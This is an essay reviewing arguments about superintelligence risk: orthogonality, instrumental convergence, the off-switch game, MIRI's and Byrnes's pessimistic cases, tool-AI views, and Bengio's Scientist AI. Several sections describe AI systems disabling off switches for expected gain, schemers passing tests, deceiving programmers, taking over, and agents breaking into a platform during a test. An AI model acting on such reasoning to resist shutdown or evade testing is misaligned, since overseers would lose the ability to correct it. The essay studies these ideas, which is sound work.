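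People generalise from human minds because they know no others well. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, yet their brains were nearly identical. He repeats Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently never asked why a giant insect would find her attractive. An AI could be stranger than the insect, which would have evolved and so would probably care about food, injury and its young, whereas an AI need not care about any of these. By the same reasoning, we have no particular grounds for expecting an AI to be spiteful.

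In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects to a stronger use of this idea. Once head of research at the institute that became MIRI, he recalls its members arguing that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans. He grants that this is probably true, but replies that nobody will choose a mind at random. He says developers will make what he calls "mind children", which start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some people.

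Goertzel is right about this. We can't predict what laboratories will build from the number of possible minds, any more than we can predict what a chemist will make next from the number of possible molecules. Yudkowsky's count shows that nobody can rule out a dangerous superintelligence just by thinking about what intelligence is. To show that one is likely, he needs an argument about how people make AI systems.

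### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a mind, however intelligent or unintelligent, could in principle have more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach one's ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike an instrumental goal such as money, which most people want as a means to other things. The name compares intelligence and final goals to the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other. A superintelligence might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

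The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, because it wouldn't have the memory. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act supports the thesis. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact about human suffering and still have no wish to prevent it. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. If some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might still have another desire strong enough to override them, or become superintelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

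Bostrom also considers the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man might still be superb at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. This makes the thesis partly true by definition, much like Deutsch's claim that every AGI is a person. But the definition suits Bostrom's purpose, since a machine that planned superbly would be just as dangerous if it lacked some higher kind of reason. Deutsch's claim that a single-minded system loses its creativity would be a more serious objection if it were right, because a fixed goal would then limit even the system's planning.

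*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then writing as if they had shown that it is likely. Bostrom's own paper is fairly careful about this, though it does say that a machine that cared only about pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. That was a reasonable guess in 2012, when many researchers expected to write a machine's goals by hand. Developers now train models on enormous amounts of human writing, which makes it much easier to produce a system that talks sensibly about kindness than one obsessed with pi, although a system can talk that way without being kind.

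### Whether a cleverer machine would be a better one

Many people first react to the paperclip story by thinking that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to see that paperclips aren't worth it. Müller and Cannon (2021) turn this reaction into an argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They think the standard case for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something as bad) uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape our control relies on general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, while the claim that intelligence can go with any goal relies on instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal already set. But humans can think about whether their goals are worth having, and a general superintelligence should be able to do that too.

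Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. To become a danger, the machine would have to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Neither thought is about Go, so the machine must be able to look beyond the game. They ask why it would then never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

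In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the machine could think about its final goal but would rarely have a reason to change it. A paperclip maximiser, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, might consider whether its goal should be to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would produce, and by that standard switching is a mistake. Likewise, the Go machine can understand the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility". But if utility means winning at Go, the sentence is false, and a more intelligent machine would be less likely to believe it.

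The general in Müller and Cannon's example actually supports Häggström's view. She takes a much broader view than the foot soldier because she reconsiders which battles to fight, but she never thinks to ask whether her side deserves to win. A machine could think as broadly as she does and be no more inclined to change sides.

Häggström allows that an AI might change its own goal in unusual cases. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it could find unless the paperclip maximiser adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agreed. The maximiser would then rewrite its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

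The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't simply recognise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been paperclips, though he admits that this reply is somewhat circular. It also assumes that a superintelligence would have a stable final goal, which is one of the things Müller and Cannon doubt. Human beings don't obviously have one. Häggström attributes that to our confusion about what we want, but the lack of a stable final goal may equally be a feature of general intelligence.

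Häggström thinks intelligence would guarantee goodness only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them would act on them. He calls this combination "the Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung similarly holds that an opponent of orthogonality must show that moral knowledge limits which final goals a system can have. Showing that a superintelligence would know a great deal about ethics isn't enough, since some professors of ethics behave badly.

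Even the Tall Order might not keep humans safe. Häggström points out that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a perfectly moral superintelligence might turn all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human bodies. Müller and Cannon acknowledge some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse the conclusion. They also accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage. So somebody could agree with most of their paper and still want the precautions that Bostrom wants.

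Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, reaches a hopeful conclusion without assuming objective moral truths. He starts by pointing out that goals are vague. An instruction to maximise paperclips leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that will never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into paperclips. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was. Petersen thinks it would do this by making its beliefs and aims fit together as well as possible.

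Petersen's next argument depends on how easily software can be copied. A machine that plans for the future expects its later versions and its copies to carry on its aims, and no sharp line separates a later version from a separate descendant. Petersen argues that the machine would look backwards in the same way and see itself as carrying on the aims of the people who made it. They wanted useful paperclips, so it would too. Its designers' aims are bound up with other people's, and a machine that tried to fit everybody's aims together would be doing something very close to ethics.

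The weak point in Petersen's argument is the assumption that a machine would look back to its makers' intentions to work out its own goals. People know that sexual desire helped spread their ancestors' genes, and they use contraception anyway. A machine could likewise understand exactly why its makers wanted paperclips without adopting their purposes. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and he concedes that his argument wouldn't apply to a machine whose goal was simple enough to specify exactly.

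Goertzel points out that mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and also warmer, and that humans, who are more intelligent still, extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals. He accepts that a brilliant mind could in theory have stupid values but thinks that in practice intelligence and good values develop together. But mammals feed and protect their young, which may explain their warmth better than their intelligence does. A reader of Caplan's post argued that humans are nice to one another largely because they depend on one another. A superintelligence that didn't depend on us would lack that reason to be nice.

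### Why different goals lead to the same plans

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that we can predict some of what a superintelligence would do even if we can't predict what it would ultimately want. He expects almost any advanced system to try to improve itself, to protect its goals from modification, to protect itself from harm, and to acquire resources. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom named the idea "instrumental convergence". He finds the word "drive" misleading because the machine need not feel any urge, just as people can have a good reason to file a tax return without having a drive to do it.

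Suppose an agent expects to obtain 100 units of whatever it values if it keeps running, but there's a 30% chance that somebody will switch it off first, in which case it gets nothing. It could disable the switch, which would use up 5 units. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.7 × 100 = 70 units on average. If it disables the switch, it gets 100 − 5 = 95. Disabling the switch is the better option whether the units are paperclips, digits of pi or patients cured of cancer. The agent doesn't need to fear death to choose it. It only needs a goal that it can't achieve once it's switched off, like the robot in Russell's example that has to fetch coffee.

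The result depends on the numbers. If the chance of being switched off were only 4%, the agent would leave the switch alone, because that would be worth 96 units and disabling it only 95. The example also assumes that disabling the switch is certain to work. If the attempt had a 40% chance of failing and getting the agent shut down at once, it would be worth only 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55, which is less than 70. Guards and alarms can therefore make an agent with bad aims behave well. But the agent's chance of success presumably rises as it becomes more capable, and at some point the guards are no longer enough. Bostrom warns that a machine calculating pi might cooperate with us while this served its purpose, then take a "sinister turn" as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying us.

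The agent in the example also values something that it can get only by staying on. An agent concerned only with the next ten minutes would have little reason to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. Software may also have less reason than we do to survive as an individual, since a copy with the same goal could pursue it just as well. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes how such systems would have reason to make copies and spread them out so that losing any one mattered less, which would make switching off the agent much harder than unplugging one machine.

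An agent's tendency to protect its goals also has exceptions. Bostrom suggests that an agent might give itself the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others inspect it to confirm this, because nobody would make a deal with it otherwise. This is encouraging, but it applies only while the agent needs partners.

The most surprising argument is that an agent with a limited goal could still want unlimited resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check, again and again, that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the last but still worth something, so the agent will keep checking if there is no penalty for using resources and it has no better use for them. A small penalty would stop it. Bostrom accepts that rivals of similar power or expensive technology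 would also change the calculation, but his most alarming examples involve a superintelligence that faces neither.

Such a machine might not need to harm us, since there is so much matter and energy elsewhere. Another reader of Caplan's post quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects very intelligent AIs to be interested mainly in one another, just as humans are interested mainly in other humans. He says we are much smarter than ants but don't exterminate them except when they invade our homes. MIRI answers that humans could build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would be a far greater threat to the first than any ant colony is to us.

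Others hope that trade would protect us, because in economic theory even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse. MIRI replies that this argument fails when the stronger party can gain more by taking what the weaker one has. People used horses while they needed them, and after the car was invented they turned many of the surplus horses into glue.

### The off-switch game

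The agent that compares 95 with 70 is certain about what it wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, shows that uncertainty can reverse the result. The paper describes a game between a human and a robot that is considering some action. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

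The robot is of the kind Russell proposes. Its only aim is the human's good, but it is unsure what that is. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to its being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot waits, an informed human will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, which is worth 0. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6, so the robot leaves the decision to the human. Being switched off benefits this robot by preventing the −20, whereas it was only a loss for the agent in the earlier example.

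Waiting can also be best for a robot that is fairly confident it's right. If the chance of harm is only 0.1, acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, while waiting is worth 9. Waiting is better because it prevents harm, so its advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. With one chance in a thousand of harm, the advantage is only 0.02, and even a slight inconvenience from waiting would outweigh it.

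Human error also changes the result. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time, and the chance of harm is again 0.1. Waiting is now worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 20 = 6.25, which is less than 7, so the robot goes ahead without asking. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler turn it off.

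*The Off-Switch Game* proves that when the human is perfectly rational, a robot that is unsure whether its action is good or bad always does better by waiting. A robot that is certain will wait only if the human is perfectly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will, as the example of the human who errs a quarter of the time shows.

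The favourable result depends on several assumptions. The robot's goal must be the human's good, and the robot must be unsure what that requires. The human must understand the proposed action and usually choose well, and waiting for the human's decision must have little or no downside. A paperclip maximiser does not meet the first condition. It could be completely unsure what people value and still have no reason to consult them, because their values don't affect the number of paperclips.

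A superintelligence would also make it much harder to assume that the human chooses well. If it proposed to redesign a country's power grid, the engineers reviewing the plan might not know whether it was worth +10 or −20. The robot might detect this and give their judgment about as little weight as the car gives the toddler's. The off-switch game is still valuable because it shows that a rational machine need not resist being switched off. The remaining problem is giving a machine the right goal, and MIRI thinks nobody knows how to do that.

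### MIRI's case for expecting disaster

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act soon and aggressively, which is why they want to ban the development of superintelligence. To justify so high an estimate, they have to show that a superintelligence would pursue goals at all, that its goals would be the wrong ones, and that we would lose the conflict, which is much more than showing that a machine with terrible goals is possible.

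MIRI argues that persistence helps make a system good at long and difficult tasks. When an opponent blocks one of its plans, Stockfish, the leading chess program, finds another. A system running a large engineering project would have to deal with obstacles in the same way. If its goals were wrong, the people trying to correct them would be obstacles too. MIRI noted that ChatGPT was bad at long projects and didn't seem to have goals of its own, and thought the two facts were connected. AI systems have since become much better at long tasks. If MIRI is right, they should also be getting harder to divert from what they are doing.

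The essay's reason for expecting the wrong goals is that developers don't write a modern AI's goals into it. They set up a training process that adjusts the system until it behaves as they want. MIRI says this may not give the system the goals they intended, just as training a tiger not to eat you doesn't make it want you to live. It also compares training to evolution, which shaped human beings to pass on their genes and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Training might likewise produce a system whose real goals match the intended ones only under the conditions of training.

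The comparison shows that a process can miss its target, but not by how much. People who like sweets mostly still feed themselves and their children. Evolution also had no foresight, whereas developers can examine a system and retrain it if they dislike what they find. MIRI replies that a system clever enough to know it's being tested would behave well until it had a real chance to take power. This is a serious difficulty. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be trustworthy or scheming, and that trustworthy machines always pass your test while schemers pass it half the time. A pass then raises the chance that the machine is trustworthy from a half to two thirds. If schemers pass every time, the chance stays at a half, however many tests you run.

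But we can't judge from the machine's skill at hiding how likely it was to be a schemer in the first place. Here MIRI relies on the claim that most possible goals would be very bad for us, and compares the future to a lottery in which most tickets lose. Goertzel's objection about random minds applies to this claim. He adds that training has a real influence on language models' behaviour, which he takes as a hint that machines can learn values. MIRI could answer that the influence is only superficial. That may be true, but it is a claim about training methods, and experiments will do more to settle it than counting possible goals.

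To judge who would win a conflict between humans and AI, MIRI asks us to imagine the AI as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as we do. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. Experiments would slow them down, as Deutsch and Pinker say, but MIRI expects them to work like the designers of space probes, who plan very carefully because they can't run many tests. Russell compares the conflict to playing chess against a modern program, with the world as the board.

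A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* thought that MIRI relied too heavily on a very fast transition to superintelligence. The commenter argued that if people had three years to work with AIs of nearly human ability before any became clearly superintelligent, it would be much harder to say whether an AI takeover was likely. Researchers could use that time to study the systems and perhaps use them to make safer ones, but companies could also use it to make people depend on them.

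Caplan rejected the fast transition altogether. In 2016 he wrote that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars before his younger son was old enough to drive, ten years later. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities well before then. AI progress in general has not been as slow as Caplan expected, though this doesn't show that a fast transition will happen.

Caplan's other objection has held up better. He called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature or group, including humanity, is automatically nice. He thought Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that premise plausible, but only because he expected governments to make un-nice AIs on purpose, and he didn't think these would be any scarier than the un-nice governments we already have.

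Caplan is right that the stronger premise is the one that matters. But one of his readers noticed that he had already agreed that a machine with almost any goal would want resources and would deceive its programmers. If so, an ordinary mistake about its goal would be enough to make an AI dangerous, without anyone intending it. The comparison with governments is also less comforting than it sounds, because a cruel government needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can desert, leak or refuse to pay. A superintelligence that could do all their jobs itself would not depend on their cooperation.

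### Ruthless by default

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AGI that would learn and plan much as a brain does, gives a different reason to expect the worst in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an imagined conversation with an optimist. Byrnes uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that lies, cheats and steals whenever this is useful to it. Such a system has no malice toward people, but it doesn't care whether they live or die.

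The optimist complains that this is a very strange thing to expect. Byrnes agrees that it would be strange in a random object, but an AI that could run an innovative company for years, or invent a new science, would not be one. Almost everything it could do at any moment would lead nowhere, so something must explain how it keeps finding the few actions that succeed. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

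One source of danger is what Byrnes calls consequentialism, in which a system searches for actions that will bring about the future it prefers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, tends to produce this. Byrnes says that such systems use any means available unless their programmers go out of their way to prevent it, and that nobody yet knows how to do so reliably. A system that starts with the idea that it's good for the human to be happy may end up maximising the probability that the human is happy, perhaps by forcibly drugging them. Similarly, "It's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". Humans also plan and pursue goals, but evolution gave us social instincts that restrain us.

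The other explanation is imitation. A language model first learns to predict what people would write, and it can then write the same thing itself. Byrnes thinks today's models get almost all their ability this way. The people they imitate mostly aren't ruthless, so the models aren't either. He therefore considers their good conduct weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, because he thinks imitation can never produce one. Someone who has copied out an honest colleague's letters for years has sent only honest letters, but that tells you little about what he'll write when he faces a problem his colleague never did.

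Byrnes concludes that if language models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond what humans already know, and researchers will eventually build superintelligence some other way. The alternative is that somebody finds out how to take language models far beyond human knowledge, which he thinks would require the full power of consequentialism. In either case, he expects the resulting AI to be ruthless unless there is a theoretical breakthrough first.

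In the comments, Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position went from the Stone Age to modern science without anyone giving them the answers. Byrnes doesn't think language models could do this. If they could, he thinks they would have to choose which new ideas to keep based on whether the ideas worked. After enough centuries, nearly everything in the models would come from that process, and little would remain of what they had learned from human writing, including its decency.

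One commenter replied that humans also judge ideas by whether they work, and most inventors are not sociopaths. The commenter suggested that a model that imitated people well enough might learn how they invent things and keep their scruples too. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not the process that takes him from one to the other.

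Byrnes's argument is strongest against the assumption that a chatbot's good manners will survive any amount of further training. It's weaker as a prediction of ruthlessness, because the two kinds of learning he describes, by imitation and from results, can be combined. Most human experts start by imitating their teachers and then learn from their own successes and failures, and the second stage doesn't usually erase the first. Developers already train models in both ways. A commenter pointed out that reward-based training is a growing share of the total, and it contributed to AI's recent mathematical proofs. This is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's view that the models' abilities come almost entirely from imitation.

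It also makes his prediction easier to test. If rewarding success makes systems ruthless, models should become less scrupulous as developers reward success more. Running a business for a year would be a much better test of this than mathematics, because a ruthless model could often make more money by deceiving a customer but would gain little from a faulty proof.

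## The view that AI should remain a tool

Byrnes and MIRI expect a superintelligence to pursue its own goals. Others reply that nobody has to build a machine like that. They think AI should do jobs for people and have no ambitions, and many of them think people who fear a hostile machine are projecting human motives onto something that need not have any. But they disagree about how hard it will be to keep AI a tool, so they favor very different policies.

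### Motives that come from evolution

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), Pinker compares the fear of a robot takeover to a worry that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He thinks people with this fear confuse intelligence with motivation. The two are linked in humans because natural selection is competitive, and our ancestors used their intelligence to dominate rivals and amass resources. A designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, who barbecue themselves for people to eat.

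Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. They also argued that intelligence by itself does not make animals domineering. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. LeCun and Zador were more worried about AI weapons and lost jobs. They wrote that even if superintelligent robots fought a third world war, the robots would remain under our command.

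Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017), an essay by a psychologist, tries to explain why fear of malicious AI is so common. Our ancestors had good reason to be wary of strangers, and finding a sophisticated weapon near an abandoned camp was more alarming than finding a fishing pole. The essay suggests that the same wariness shapes our stories about aliens and ghosts. In almost every ghost story, death turns an ordinary person into a remorseless psychopath but leaves their memory intact, and hardly anyone asks why death would have this effect.

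Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, attributes the fear of AGI to three fallacies: anthropomorphism, the idea that a machine could have general intelligence at all, and the assumption that superior calculation would give it unlimited control over physical resources and institutions. Mueller thinks the fear distracts from the risks of particular AI applications and encourages governments to centralise control of the digital economy.

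Explaining why people fear something doesn't show that it is safe. The Quillette essay mentions the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, which makes visitors' palms sweat although they are in no danger. Their palms would sweat just as much on an unsafe walkway. We know this one is safe because engineers calculated how much weight the glass could hold.

Anthropomorphism is a fair charge against anyone who expects a machine to hate us or enjoy power, but not against Omohundro and Bostrom, who expect a machine to seek resources and resist shutdown only because doing so would help it achieve its other goals. They agree with Pinker that intelligence and motivation are separate. LeCun and Zador write that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it, which is reassuring only if we know how to set them.

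### Brakes and bicycle tyres

Pinker's second argument is about engineering. In his dialogue with Deutsch, he denied that a creative machine must be disobedient, and he told Walker that people should make AIs to be tools, not agents or rivals. Nobody designs a car and then adds brakes as a safety measure, because a car is supposed to go where the driver wants and stop when the driver wants. Nor does a separate team of engineers keep bicycle tyres from blowing out. Pinker therefore thinks every AI researcher should be a safety researcher.

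He also thinks the paperclip story is self-refuting, because it requires people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The machine must also be able to rewire human brains yet unable to work out what someone meant by a simple request. In Popular Science, he compares the story to the television comedy *Get Smart*, in which a robot responds to "Kill the light" by shooting it.

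Pinker is right that a capable machine would understand the request, and today's language models usually do. But the people who worry about the paperclip scenario mostly expect the machine to know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue a different goal. His point about testing is more relevant, because engineers would use tests to discover that goal.

Walker asked whether the most reckless developers were the real problem, especially if cutting corners on safety got them to AGI sooner. Pinker replied that building a sophisticated system takes a large network of people, which is subject to the ordinary constraints of companies and institutions, and that a teenager in a basement is unlikely to defeat all the technology companies and governments combined. This is a good answer to the concern about lone developers, but Walker had also asked about a race to AGI, in which the competitors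 would be companies.

Some of what Pinker wrote about the technology in 2018 was wrong or soon out of date. He knew of no projects to build an AGI, although OpenAI published its definition of AGI that year, and he described AI programs of the time as idiot savants that could hardly cope with a new problem. Neither claim affects his argument about brakes, which depends on AI developers behaving like makers of cars and bicycles, who had decades of accidents to learn from.

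### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest defence of the tool view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that people can and should remain in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

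Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability must turn into power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI system has only the power that people give it, and engineers already know many ways to limit that power. They can restrict a program to the files it needs for its task, stop it automatically when it crosses a threshold, or make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work. They also expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

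Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the paperclip story. They imagine a robot sent to a shop to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. MIRI worries that a deceptive machine would pass every test, but Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

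Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through research. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a major goal. But a deceptive AI system, unlike an asteroid, might behave differently when it detects a test. More observation would then help only if developers could test the system undetected or see what was happening inside it.

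On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The same persuasive email could be used for marketing or for fraud. They would therefore put most of the defences outside the model, such as in email filters and browsers that block malicious websites. They call this general approach resilience and contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can have powerful AI.

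In their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add that nonproliferation would gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are months behind the best ones. Nuclear controls work somewhat better because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather help hospitals and power grid operators find their security flaws, and screen orders for synthetic biology materials that someone could use to make a weapon.

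They acknowledge that this policy has a drawback. Making powerful AI widely available would help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Concentrating AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would worsen the dangers they consider more likely, such as inequality and the abuse of power. They recommend keeping AI open for now and being ready to change course. That is reasonable as long as evidence that a model is dangerous appears before its release, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

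The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), asks whether AI is normal at all. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he accepts their view that AI affects jobs slowly but not their view of its risks, because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. *AI is not normal technology* similarly objects that a technology can differ from earlier ones even if its effects are gradual at first. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to change how it works. Their argument about misuse instead relies on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do.

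### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also wants AI without ambitions, but he thinks companies are training ambitions into it. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he explained that language models first learn to imitate people and can pick up human drives such as self-preservation in the process. Developers then reward the answers that people like, which teaches the models to win approval and not necessarily to do what people want. If Bengio is right, LeCun and Zador's argument has a gap, because AI systems that never went through natural selection can still pick up the drives it gave humans by learning from human writing.

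His alternative, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely a statement is to be true rather than predict what a person would say next. It could learn from mostly the same data as a language model, but its developers would label mathematical proofs, the outputs of programs and scientific measurements as facts. They would label other text only as something that somebody said, and the system would have to explain why they said it. A language model trained on thousands of posts claiming that the Earth is flat learns how to write another one, whereas Scientist AI would look for the best explanation of the posts, which is that the people who wrote them have a false belief. If someone asked it whether the Earth is flat, it would have no stake in the answer and would give a very low probability, along with a measure of how reliable that estimate was.

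The first use Bengio proposes for this predictor is as a guardrail on other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability was too high. Choosing the limit would be difficult because it would have to depend on how many actions the agent would take. If the guardrail allowed any action with up to a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, an agent that took 10,000 independent actions at that limit would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one.

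Wiblin objected that people want agents and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio replied that he had recently found a way to turn it into one. A user can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve a goal safely, and an agent can use the answers to choose its actions. Bengio believes this agent could have the same kind of mathematical guarantee as the predictor, that the probability of it doing harm because of goals nobody gave it is vanishingly small.

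Such an agent would still search for actions that achieve a goal, which is what Byrnes expects to make a system ruthless, but every option would come with an honest estimate of its harm. The agent's safety would then depend on whether the question about harm covered everything people care about. For example, if the predictor were asked only whether anyone would be injured, a plan to bankrupt a town could pass even though the predictor's answer was honest.

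In April 2026 the project was still mostly theory, and Bengio had not yet published the mathematics. LawZero, the organisation he founded to develop Scientist AI, had raised about $35 million and hoped for hundreds of millions with government support. Training a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions. LawZero planned to train small models with the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also planned to retrain existing models to behave more like Scientist AI, which would be quicker but would lose the guarantees.

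Critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice and think it may come too late to matter. Bengio answers that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, and that it would be foolish to rely entirely on patching systems that may learn to evade the patches. This is a good argument for funding his research, but it doesn't show that the research is likely to succeed.

Bengio also asks companies not to let AI systems they can't trust design the next generation. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, expect AI to play a gradually larger part in AI development and see no need for a special prohibition. Bengio doesn't think a safe design would be enough, because somebody could remove the guardrail or use a perfectly honest system to build a dictatorship. He now considers extreme concentration of power probably more likely than accidental loss of control. He therefore wants a coalition of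 countries to develop advanced AI together and promise not to use it to dominate others.

### The agents that companies already sell

In 2019 LeCun dismissed the debate about killer robots as an argument about "the sex of angels", and said it would remain one until there was a visible path to autonomous AI systems with non-trivial intelligence (The Next Web, *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots*). By 2026 companies were selling such systems. When Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. They still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

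The success of agents suggests that customer demand alone won't keep AI a tool, though it doesn't show that building agents is wise. An assistant that asks permission at every step saves much less work than one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this. They write that if a person must approve every action, either the person will approve actions without really checking them or the product will lose to a less safe competitor. Even so, they expected market forces to favour well-controlled AI, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth buying.

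That expectation looked weaker after hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, and that extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment. But they admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

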